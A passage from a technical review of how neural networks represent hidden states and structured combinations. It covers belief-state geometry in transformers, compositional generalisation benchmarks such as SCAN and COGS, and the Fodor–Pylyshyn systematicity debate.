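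Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second transformer on a process that emits two random digits and then a third that shows whether they differ. This process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-digit predictions explained only 31%. The linear map recovered the full arrangement only from all the layers together. Using every layer gave the map more inputs, so this evidence is less direct than the Mess3 result.

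Training produced the linear representation, but it isn't mathematically necessary, since a hand-built transformer solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues didn't intervene on the beliefs, so they couldn't show that the network used them.

### How attention approximates the update

The update rule works through the symbols in order, because each belief depends on the one before. An attention head, by contrast, adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 get around this difficulty. After the attention step, the residual stream closely matches a sum of separate corrections:

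P(S_d) + Σₛ [P(S_d | zₛ) − P(S_d)]

Here S_d is the hidden state at the current position d, and zₛ is the symbol at position s. The sum starts with the belief before seeing any symbols, which is 1/3 for each state, and then adds what each symbol would imply on its own.

In the version of Mess3 described above, the latest symbol on its own raises the probability of its state from 1/3 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. Older symbols are weaker evidence because the state may have changed since. If x is the probability of moving to a particular other state, the correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step since the symbol appeared, which is 0.55 when x is 0.15. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the attention weights fell at the same rate and hardly depended on which symbols appeared. The vectors the head passed on pointed towards the corners of the triangle.

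The sum is an approximation because it gives a symbol the same weight whatever came before it. After a long run of one symbol, the corrections add up to 0.267/(1 − 0.55) = 0.593, which would put the probability of its state at 0.93, but the exact belief levels off at 0.82. The sums therefore form a fractal with a different shape from that of the exact beliefs. This fractal appears between the attention step and the layer of neurons that follows it, and the neurons then reshape it into the fractal of exact beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues derived the first shape from theory, but they don't have a full mathematical description of how the neurons reshape it.

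Their theory also predicts that a transformer needs two attention heads when x is above 1/3. In that case, the state is more likely to move to any given other state than to stay where it is, and 1 − 3x is negative. A symbol from one step ago is then evidence against its state, and a symbol from two steps ago is evidence for it. A single head can't alternate between negative and positive corrections because attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head did worse on such data. With two heads, one handled the positive corrections and the other the negative ones, as predicted.

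### Separate beliefs for separate parts

Mess3 has only one hidden state at a time. Most things worth predicting have several parts that change at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. With five parts of three states each, a belief about the whole assigns a probability to each of 3⁵ = 243 combinations. These probabilities add up to 1, so the belief varies in 242 dimensions. A separate belief about each part varies in two dimensions, which makes 10 for all five parts.

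Suppose the hidden process has only two parts, and an observer's beliefs about their states are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4). Storing these four numbers side by side gives what mathematicians call a direct sum. If the parts are independent given the symbols so far, multiplying the separate beliefs gives the joint belief, which has one number for each combination of states: 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08. This is called the tensor product. But if the observer knows that both parts are in their first state or both are in their second, with equal probability, the separate beliefs are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), the same as for an observer who knows nothing.

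This use of "tensor product" differs from Smolensky's. His method multiplies each filler by its role. If the parts are the roles, the beliefs are the fillers, and the role vectors are perpendicular, his method gives the separate beliefs side by side. The joint belief is instead the product of the fillers with each other.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a process with five independent parts. Three were Mess3 processes, and two came from a more general family whose hidden state is also a list of three numbers, though these needn't be probabilities. At each step, the five parts together determined which of 432 tokens appeared. The transformers received only an arbitrary number for each token, so nothing in the input marked the parts.

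In a transformer with 120 numbers per vector, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream after training. The theory predicted 10 for separate beliefs about each part of the hidden process and 135 for a joint belief, which has 242 dimensions in total. Although 135 dimensions can't fit in 120 numbers, lack of space doesn't explain the result, because transformers with 480 numbers per vector gave similar results. Shai and colleagues also varied one part at a time while holding the others fixed, and found that the five parts occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. The token vectors already separated the parts before any attention.

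They next made the parts depend on each other in two ways. In the first experiment, the parts formed a chain in which each one's behaviour depended on the outputs of those before it. The outputs can be recovered from the token, so the beliefs can still be separated without loss, and the transformer again kept them separate.

In the second experiment, a random token sometimes replaced the true one. An observer can't tell when this has happened, and that uncertainty links the beliefs about all five parts, so keeping a separate belief about each part loses information. The transformers still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to this when few tokens were replaced, but when more were replaced they later used more dimensions and predicted better. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are inherently biased toward representing the parts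 separately. But in all these processes, the belief about each part corresponds exactly to a prediction of that part's next output, so the experiments can't show which of the two the transformers represent.

### Agents that respond to each other

In the chain, influence runs in only one direction. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that influence each other in a loop. Each agent is a small random machine with a hidden memory, which receives a symbol from the other, updates its memory and sends a symbol back. The paper proves that an observer who sees every symbol can keep a separate belief about each agent without losing information, if the agents' memories start out independent. The symbols carry all the influence between the agents, so once the observer has seen them, knowing one agent's memory would not help to infer the other's.

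In a transformer trained on the exchanges of two agents, linear probes recovered the beliefs about both almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992. To test whether the transformer used these beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent, in that agent's subspace, with one from a different sequence and left the belief about the other agent alone. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the result expected if it had no effect and the prediction an ideal observer would make with this mixture of beliefs. Mixing the old and new beliefs in different proportions gave intermediate predictions. But some other processes could not be steered effectively this way.

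Keeping beliefs separate saves more dimensions as the number of agents grows. In a version of the game of telephone, where each agent passes its output to the next, five agents require 40 dimensions for separate beliefs and 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 for a joint one. The beliefs that occur fill only part of these spaces, but a joint belief would still need 124 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation. With three to five agents, the number of dimensions the transformers used was within one of the prediction for separate beliefs.

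Hiding some of the symbols removes this advantage. If an observer can't see what one agent sent, each possible message implies a different combination of memories for the sender and receiver, so the observer's beliefs about the two agents become linked. In one set of processes, this raised the ideal belief from 8 dimensions to about 22. The transformers' representations grew from 16 dimensions to 27 on average, and they grew in all ten comparisons.

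Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents in a loop. Finding separate beliefs inside a network therefore shows only that its data can be described compactly in this way, not that separate agents produced the data.

### Graphs in the prompt

The networks described so far learned their process in training, but language models can also pick up a hidden structure from the prompt alone. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. Their prompts listed the words visited by a random walk that moved one square horizontally or vertically at each step. Llama 3.1 8B had to continue the list with a word next to the previous word on the grid.

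The researchers averaged each word's vectors over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. After enough steps of the walk, the words formed a grid. When the walk followed a ring of words, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides of the ring by layer 26, as in the prompt. The network's weights stayed fixed here, though networks can also form maps of graphs that they have memorised in their weights.

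Park and colleagues measured the fit with the quantity

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours on the graph and 0 for other pairs. E is small when neighbouring words have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, which suggests that the map forms first and the predictions follow. A model could also do well by copying earlier transitions, as induction heads do, but the accuracy of such a strategy rose along a different curve.

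The new shape doesn't always replace the old one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual weekly circle still dominated the vectors. The scrambled ring appeared in the next two directions, and with enough context the model followed it.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks on two graphs in one prompt. At intermediate mixtures, the model's vectors held the shapes of both graphs at once in perpendicular subspaces, which would be hard to explain if the model were only copying earlier transitions. Patching late layers with vectors from another prompt almost completely transferred that prompt's preference for one of the graphs. The researchers conclude that the model infers the structure and copies earlier transitions in parallel.

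A model that has formed a map may still struggle to use it for something else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) first tested a small change to the task on four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. The models reliably continued the walk when it was the beginning of their own reply. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to start a new reply, although their vectors matched the graph at least as well as in the first case.

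Lepori and colleagues then followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as "replace each word with the one two places below it on the grid", without stating the rule. The open models got at most about 40% right on the two-step rule for a 4 × 4 grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some exceeded 75%, so those models could usually work out the rule. The words' vectors also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk, and Lepori and colleagues describe the maps as "largely inert".

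They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can write out their reasoning before answering. Some of these models did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates. All four models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

### From synthetic processes to natural text

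Going from a small transformer trained on Mess3 to a language model reading ordinary text changes both the network and the data. Researchers have mostly studied these changes one at a time.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, again used artificial data, but studied large language models. They gave six open models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

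These scores are partly inflated. When Balcells and colleagues used sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before, the probes still recovered the beliefs surprisingly accurately in three of the four families of processes. A large part of a belief depends on the last few letters, which are easy to read from the vectors. The difference in scores between these sequences and the real ones is more informative, and it tended to be larger where the theory predicted it would be. In two families, the probes also recovered the beliefs better than a linear map from the correct next-letter probabilities could have.

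Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief at the last ten letters. In the final third of the layers, this changed the predictions to match the new belief, while a random belief had no such effect. But a belief includes a prediction for the next letter, and the edit may have changed the predictions only through that part. They were able to change the rest of the belief separately and detect the change in later layers, but it is unknown whether this affects predictions further ahead. They also selected processes that the models predicted well, so the results may not hold for other processes.

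Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, instead kept the network small and made the data more realistic. A language model, Gemma 2 2B, wrote 400,000 short documents while he pushed its residual stream along one of eight unrelated feature directions. The active direction was the hidden state. It lasted about 20 tokens on average, then moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Because Jerpelea controlled the process, he could calculate the exact belief at every token. He then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone.

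A linear probe recovered the beliefs from this transformer with an R² of only 0.49. The probe identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. Most of that R² doesn't depend on knowing how the state moves, because a second transformer, trained on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The two transformers did equally well before the first change of state, when knowing about the ring doesn't help, so the 0.08 gap probably reflects what the first one had learned about the ring.

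Jerpelea also looked at how the network arranged the eight states. Averaging the vectors for each state produced a ring, but this could have been an artefact. Just after a change, the vectors may still hold traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. When he used only tokens from before the first change, the ring was no longer visible in the main directions of variation. However, a circular pattern in the correct order still explained 38% of the differences between the states, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the two comparison networks, the correct order did not stand out from the others. How a hidden variable changes over time may therefore help explain why some concepts, such as the days of the week, lie on a circle.

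Evidence from large models reading ordinary text is much weaker. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched pretrained models for groups of features that form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and describes its findings as preliminary. Several overlapping features can produce such a shape even if the model represents no such belief, and nobody knows the hidden states of ordinary text well enough to calculate the correct beliefs for comparison. Shai and colleagues also pointed out in 2024 that a full belief about everything that influences a text would need far more dimensions than a residual stream has. A language model would have to compress it, for example by representing separate beliefs about separate parts.

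## Do structured representations lead to correct handling of new combinations?

A network that builds "cats as subject" out of reusable parts should, in principle, be able to build a pairing it has never seen. Researchers call correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts compositional generalisation. To measure it, they have to withhold combinations from the network's training. DISCOVER's test on withheld pairs doesn't measure it, because the networks had already seen those pairs in training.

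### SCAN and COGS

SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, consists of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. A network has to translate each command into a list of actions. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "jump opposite left and walk thrice", which becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. In the best-known test, the training data contain "jump" only as a command on its own, while other verbs also appear in longer commands such as "look twice". The network then has to translate commands such as "jump twice".

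COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced in 2020, tests whether networks can translate English sentences into logical formulas that represent their meanings. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula has to describe an eating event with a hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. One test uses "hedgehog" as an object after the network has seen it only as a subject in training. Other tests change the form of a verb, nest phrases more deeply than in training, or move a modifier from the object to the subject, so that a network trained on "Noah ate the cake on the plate" has to interpret "The cake on the table burned".

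Vegner and colleagues compare such tests using three levels that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. Weak systematicity covers new sentences in which every word is in a position it has already occupied. Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with embedded clauses. Strong systematicity requires handling words in positions they never occupied in training. The table shows the level each test requires and how the first networks did:

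| Test | What is new | Level required | Early accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random split | The whole command | Probably weak | Over 99% |
| SCAN, length | Longer action sequences | At least quasi | At most 21% |
| SCAN, "jump" | A verb previously seen only alone | Strong, without recursion | About 1% at best |
| COGS | Words in new roles, and new structures | Strong | 16–35% on average |

These scores come from small networks trained from scratch in 2018 and 2020 and don't describe current language models. By 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues had got a GPT-3 model to solve more than 99% of SCAN's length test by giving it 14 worked examples and having it break each command into simpler ones.

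Outsiders don't know which combinations a large language model saw in training, so it is hard to say what such a result shows about generalisation. Vegner and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to models they train themselves. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from such models.

Even when the training data is known, a score can overstate or understate how well a network handles new combinations. Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues argued in 2018 that simple modelling tricks are enough to do well on SCAN, without structured representations. Scores on COGS were misleadingly low because its formulas contained unnecessary symbols and numbered the entities in a way that depended on word position. When Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues removed these complications in 2023, without changing what the formulas meant, the same kinds of network did much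 better on new sentence structures.

### Training on many small grammars

In 2023, Lake and Baroni used a standard transformer but changed the training. They trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own miniature language of invented words. In each episode, the network receives some examples of word sequences and the coloured circles they stand for, then has to translate new sequences. "Fep" might mean "repeat the preceding item twice" in one episode and "red" in another, so the network has to work out the meanings of words from the examples instead of memorising them. Training a network to learn new tasks in this way is called meta-learning.

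The network's accuracy was close to that of people on a similar task, who got about 81% of the answers right. Networks given a version of this training made errors on fewer than 1% of items in SCAN's "jump" test and in the COGS tests that put known words in new roles. They still failed completely on SCAN's longer sequences and on new sentence structures in COGS.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, object that the test grammars were less new than they seemed. Lake and Baroni tested the network on new combinations of three grammar rules, but 179 of the 200 validation episodes reused a combination from training if one ignores which word names which rule and which colour each word stands for. The network could therefore have memorised these combinations and learned only to fill in the current words and colours.

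Woydt and colleagues also found inconsistent errors. In one episode, the only example of a word meaning "twice" combined it with the word for "thrice", giving six circles. Other examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear, so the network could have inferred that the other word meant "twice". But it often confused the two words and got only 41% of the answers right. Woydt and colleagues consider such errors worse than a wrong assumption that a network applies consistently. However, they chose this episode because it had the lowest score, so it shows that the network can be unsystematic but doesn't show that it usually is.

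### Scale and variety

Early studies suggested that larger networks and more data would have limited benefits. *-CFQ* (2020) found that more training data helped models handle new combinations in database questions, but the task remained difficult at every training size. In 2022, Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested larger language models on similar tasks. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) reports that models with additional training on the task generally did not improve with size, and sometimes got worse. Models that learned from examples in the prompt did improve with size, but smaller models with additional training still beat them. Most researchers surveyed in *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models* (McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues, 2024) doubted that scale alone would solve the problem.

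Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that it can, under certain conditions. They built tasks from a set of modules, each of which is a matrix Θ. A task that combines three modules is the function

f(x) = Ω · ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + z₃Θ₃)x)

where the z's are the strengths of the modules and Ω is a matrix that all the tasks share. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, even before varying their strengths. A standard multi-layer perceptron received x and a description of the task, and had to compute f(x) for combinations it hadn't seen.

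The networks generalised better when trained on more tasks, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also generalised better, although they could have used the extra capacity to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate all the tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, which is far fewer than it would need to memorise every combination. This is one possible reason for the better generalisation, but the proof doesn't show that training finds the efficient solution.

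More data helped only if it covered the modules properly. Networks failed when one group of modules never appeared with the rest, because such data don't determine how the groups combine. They also did worse when some modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

Variety also matters more than quantity for images. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis and colleagues (2025) varied the number of images separately from the number of concepts and combinations. Accuracy fell by 27–95% on unseen combinations, and adding more images of the same combinations didn't close the gap. Adding more values of a concept helped even when the number of images stayed the same, and so did showing more of the possible combinations.

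With enough variety, the networks learned to represent an image as a sum of vectors, one for each concept. Such a code needs very few examples. If the vector for a red circle is "red" plus "circle", then

h(blue square) = h(red square) + h(blue circle) − h(red circle)

so three combinations are enough to determine the fourth. Uselis and colleagues proved that this structure allows perfect generalisation from a small number of combinations. The pretrained image models DINO and CLIP did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that they have only part of it.

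*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports a similar effect in robots learning to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The robots trained on a third of the possible commands. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, they succeeded on 85.1% of the remaining commands, but with four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, they succeeded on 29%. The smaller vocabulary also meant fewer training commands (16 instead of 60), so the difference could come from either the variety of words or the number of training commands.

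### Compositional vectors without compositional behaviour

McCoy and colleagues found that most of the networks they studied combine fillers and roles systematically, so the failures on SCAN and COGS are puzzling. If a network has a general way to represent nouns as objects, it should be able to represent "hedgehog" as an object.

Their proposed explanation is that networks may develop compositional representations only for the combinations they encounter in training. They illustrate it with word2vec, the method behind the analogy king − man + woman ≈ queen. Word2vec is a lookup table with a separate vector for each word, and nothing in its design connects one entry to another. Suppose training gives "king" the vector (3, 1), "man" (1, 1) and "woman" (1, 4). The analogy then predicts (3, 4) for "queen". Training moves "queen" to roughly that point because of the contexts the word appears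 in. If "queen" never appears, its vector stays at its random starting value, perhaps (−2, 0.5), and the analogy fails. The other three vectors still fit the pattern, so a researcher who examined only trained words would conclude that the whole table was compositional.

McCoy and colleagues offer this only as a thought experiment. A transformer isn't a lookup table, since it uses the same weights to compute its vectors for familiar and unfamiliar sentences. Researchers don't yet know whether, when "hedgehog" has appeared only as a subject, the transformer's vector for it as an object departs from the pattern in the same way.

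A network may also represent a new combination correctly but not use the representation. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues in which a transformer had to recombine hidden variables. The researchers could decode these variables from the transformer's activations, but it failed on new combinations. It succeeded only when they added a second network that received the decoded variables directly and used them to set the weights for the task.

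By contrast, Redhardt and colleagues found that the better a linear decoder could read the modules from their perceptrons' hidden layers, the better the networks generalised. Across six ways of describing the tasks, decoding accuracy explained 84–93% of the variation in performance. In one of the six, the input listed the modules explicitly, but networks that failed to generalise had lost this information by the deeper layers. In another, the input contained only examples of the task, and the modules weren't linearly readable from it, but networks that generalised made them readable in their hidden layers.

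They also tested four image generators from 2024 or earlier on prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". How well they could decode the requested concepts explained 49–76% of the variation in the generators' success across types of prompt. This is weaker evidence that the representation causes the success, because a complicated prompt could make both decoding and image generation worse.

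These studies measure two different things that Vegner and colleagues think researchers often confuse. Systematic behaviour means answering correctly on new combinations. Systematic representation, the subject of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, means encoding a part consistently across combinations. A network can pass a behavioural test by using a shortcut, or fail one despite having a good representation because a later step doesn't use it.

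A network trained on every letter in every position may learn a consistent code simply because the task rewards treating each pairing the same way. To find out whether it would still learn a consistent code from only half the pairings, researchers would need to examine both its vectors and its answers for the other half.

### Which tasks a compositional code can solve

Even a perfectly compositional representation may not be enough for a model to handle new combinations correctly. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) worked out the limits of such representations in kernel models, which keep the representation fixed and train only a linear readout. A kernel model's prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples. Very wide networks behave approximately like this under some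 conditions.

Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red circle is then equally similar to a blue circle and to a red square, and less similar to a blue square. For inputs with two components, a and b, the trained model's output has the form

f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b)

The last term is specific to one combination and lets the model fit any training data. For a combination absent from training, this term is zero, and the model can only add f₁(a) and f₂(b). With three or more components, it can also add the terms for any smaller combinations that appeared in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

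A kernel model can therefore learn which of two items ranks higher, because the answer can be the difference between one value for each item. It can't learn which items belong to the same group. Suppose A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, and the model should output +1 for "same" and −1 for "different". If all four pairs below are new, additivity requires

f(A, B) + f(D, E) = f(A, E) + f(D, B)

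because both sides contain the same four values. But the correct answers add up to +2 on the left and −2 on the right. No choice of values can solve this, however well the code separates the components. A network has to compare the two items instead, as attention heads can.

Kernel models can also go wrong on tasks they could solve in principle. Suppose a model learns to add numbers from −4 to 4, but sees only pairs that include 0. From 3 + 0 = 3 and 0 + 2 = 2, it could work out that 3 + 2 = 5. But training spreads the credit for the answer 3 between the number 3 and the specific pair (3, 0), and the second share is no use for a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. It shrinks every new answer by the factor

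m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S is the share of the representation devoted to each single number and p is how many numbers the model has seen paired with all the others. If S is 0.4, the remaining 0.2 represents the specific pair. With p = 1, m is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, so the model answers 3.3 instead of 5. With p = 3, it answers about 4.3.

The other danger is a shortcut in the training data. In one task, a context determines whether the first or the second feature gives the correct category. The hardest version leaves out of training every case where the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. In the remaining cases, the correct answer is category 1 two-thirds of the time in the first context, and category 2 two-thirds of the time in the second. A model that predicts the category from the context alone gets every withheld case wrong, because in those cases the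 first context goes with category 2 and the second with category 1.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found both problems in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers that they trained on images of digits or everyday objects. The networks' answers to new sums were too small, and training on more varied pairs reduced the error. The networks did worse than chance on the hardest context task. The theory doesn't cover networks that substantially change their representations during training, and Lippl and Stachenfeld didn't test it on language models.

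### When a held-out combination isn't new

All these tests assume that a combination left out of training really is new. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) checked this assumption and found that it mostly failed. In the experiment, one network, the speaker, sees a few examples of a rule that transforms a coloured grid. It sends eight symbols, from an alphabet of 32 with no assigned meanings, to a second network, the executor, which has to apply the rule to a new grid without seeing the examples.

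Each rule is a sequence of one to three operations, such as rotating the grid or changing a colour. Capone withheld 212 pairs and 300 triples of operations from training, but a withheld sequence can have the same effect as one used in training. For example, recolouring a grid and then shifting it gives the same result as shifting it first. Training also included rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of every example, which covered still more rules. Capone compared the effects of the sequences and found that only 6 of the 212 pairs computed a transformation absent from training, compared with 100 of the 300 triples. A high score on the pairs would have been almost no evidence of generalisation, so he used the 100 new triples.

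The executor reproduced the whole output grid for these triples in 19.1% of episodes when its error signal also trained the speaker, and in 15.8% when the speaker learned only from a reward for the executor's success. Replacing the symbols with unrestricted real-valued vectors gave 19.2%, so limiting the message to eight symbols reduced accuracy only slightly. These figures depend on training the speaker's visual system separately. When it was trained through the same channel instead, accuracy fell to 7.7% with the error signal and 1.7% with reward alone.

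With reward alone, training on single operations first and adding pairs and triples later gave the 15.8% accuracy. Mixing them all from the start gave only 2.3%, because the speaker began to send nearly the same message for every rule. Adding a term to the speaker's training that favoured different messages for different inputs raised the accuracy of mixed training to 15.0%.

The messages show little sign of reusable parts. If the speaker had a fixed name for each operation, its message for a pair should contain both names. But a pair's message contained the name of one of its operations only 4% of the time with reward and 2% with the error signal, compared with about 1% by chance. The two networks can therefore handle some new combinations without a code that is compositional in this simple sense. Capone found no evidence that the executor carries out the operations one after another, and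 how it combines them is still unknown.

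## Where do distributed representations differ from symbolic ones?

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are the wrong kind of system to explain how people handle new combinations of familiar parts. They compared networks with "Classical" systems, which operate on symbols, as computer programs and logical proofs do.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

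1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
3. A network whose representations lack such parts can't explain why thought is systematic.
4. A network that has such parts, and whose processes respond to their arrangement, implements a symbol system.
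5. Networks are therefore either a mistaken theory of thought or a description of the machinery that runs a symbol system.

Fodor and Pylyshyn supported the first premise with examples instead of measurements. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. They pointed out that no native speaker has this gap. They accepted some exceptions, such as idioms.

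To explain what they meant by parts, they described two machines that infer A from "A and B". One is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" activates a node labelled "A". The other writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. The expression "A&B" on the tape contains an "A", whereas in the network only the node's label does, and the network would behave the same with any other labels. The tape machine's single rule also works for new expressions, such as (A or B)&(C or D), while the network would need new nodes for them. Spreading each node over many neurons wouldn't help, because the activity of one neuron in the "A&B" pattern still wouldn't stand for A.

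For Fodor and Pylyshyn, a symbol in a Classical system is literally part of the expression that contains it. The relation between the two corresponds to a physical relation in the machine or brain, and this physical structure causes the system's behaviour. Most replies to their argument target this requirement. The argument doesn't depend on explicit rules, although many opponents thought it did, because a Classical system can have its whole program wired in as long as it operates on structured expressions.

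### Containing the parts and being able to recover them

Smolensky answered with tensor products. Neither animal's vector appears in the earlier matrix for "cats chase dogs", with rows (4, 2) and (3, −1), but unbinding recovers both. Guarini (1996) defends this as a non-Classical explanation of systematicity in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*. A network that binds this way and has vectors for Jack, Jill, loving and the three grammatical roles can represent "Jack loves Jill", "Jill loves Jack", "Jack loves Jack" and "Jill loves Jill". It can also return the subject of any of these sentences.

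In 1990 the philosopher Timothy van Gelder described this difference as one between concatenative and functional compositionality. A code has concatenative compositionality if the whole contains its parts, as the written sentence "cats chase dogs" contains the word "cats". It has functional compositionality if there are general, reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for recovering them. A simple functional code can be made with prime numbers. If "dogs" is 1, "cats" is 2 and "chase" is 3, the numbers for a sentence's first, second and third words can be used as the powers of 2, 3 and 5. "Cats chase dogs" then becomes 2² × 3³ × 5¹ = 540. The number 540 doesn't contain the three words, but factorising it recovers them in order.

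Distributed and symbolic representations can be very similar. A tensor product whose roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains each of its parts in a separate column. A linear readout recovers the animals equally well from that matrix and from the matrix above, so containing the parts makes little difference to what a later layer can do. Transformers use both, since they keep a separate vector for each word but also seem to pack several words into one vector.

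Being able to recover a sentence's parts may not be enough to make a network different from a symbol system. If the network has to unpack the sentence before doing anything with it, it is still manipulating symbols, with compression added. In 1990, David Chalmers tested whether a network could skip the unpacking. He used a kind of network designed by Jordan Pollack, which Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), illustrates with logical formulas. The network has three groups of input units, a hidden layer the size of one group, and three groups of output units, and it learns to reproduce its input. Given A, & and B, its hidden layer forms a compressed code for "A&B", and the output units restore all three symbols from it. The code can then serve as an input, so the network can also encode "C&(A&B)".

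Chalmers encoded sentences this way and trained a second network to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive. This worked for sentences the second network hadn't seen in training. But in 1994 Robert Hadley reviewed six network models, including those of Pollack, Smolensky and Chalmers, and found that none had clearly handled words in positions they never occupied in training.

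### Can recoverable parts do any causal work?

In their 1990 reply, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin defined a Classical part as one that is physically present whenever the whole is. According to Aydede, their main worry was that a part can't cause anything unless it is physically present. If the vector for dogs isn't in the matrix for "cats chase dogs", the network's processes can't be responding to it.

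They also objected that a vector has no unique set of parts. For example, (4, 3) is the sum of (1, 2) and (3, 1), but also of (2, 2) and (2, 1). Guarini answers that symbol systems also need a convention for dividing strings into parts. A machine could cut the string "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and it cuts at the spaces only because it is designed to. A tensor product network's design likewise determines how it divides vectors.

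Their objection about guarantees is harder to answer. An engineer can build a network that represents "John loves the girl" only if it can represent "the girl loves John", but could just as easily build one that links the first sentence to an unrelated one. Networks in general therefore don't explain why thought is systematic. Guarini replies that tensor product networks in particular have to be systematic. This is true of a network built to bind by tensor products, but not of one that happened to learn a similar code. In Li and Webb's experiments, networks with the same design developed a general code for roles only if their training was varied enough or long enough. However, symbol systems have a similar problem, since a grammar could allow "John" only as a subject.

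Aydede thinks both sides are wrong about what is at stake. In his view, a system has a language of thought if its representations have a combinatorial structure and its processes respond to that structure, whether or not the whole contains its parts. Logic can be written in many notations, and how the symbols are joined is a detail of the notation. On this view, a successful tensor product network would be a new and interesting kind of symbol system. He considered it unproven that a process can respond to structure when the parts aren't physically present, so he didn't claim that such networks had succeeded. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* concludes that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that their conclusion survives the counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. Fodor still rejected Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*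 (1997).

In the 1990s, neither side had the evidence that modern interventions provide on the causal objection. Constituent surgery changes only the term for one word in one role. If such terms had no causal effect, we would not expect this change to make GPT-OSS respond as it would to a different sentence. Yet the edits by McCoy and colleagues succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. The lack of a unique decomposition doesn't undermine this result. Researchers could rescale the filler and role vectors and adjust W to compensate, but the edit would stay the same because it uses only the difference between two fillers in one role, which the network's own vectors determine.

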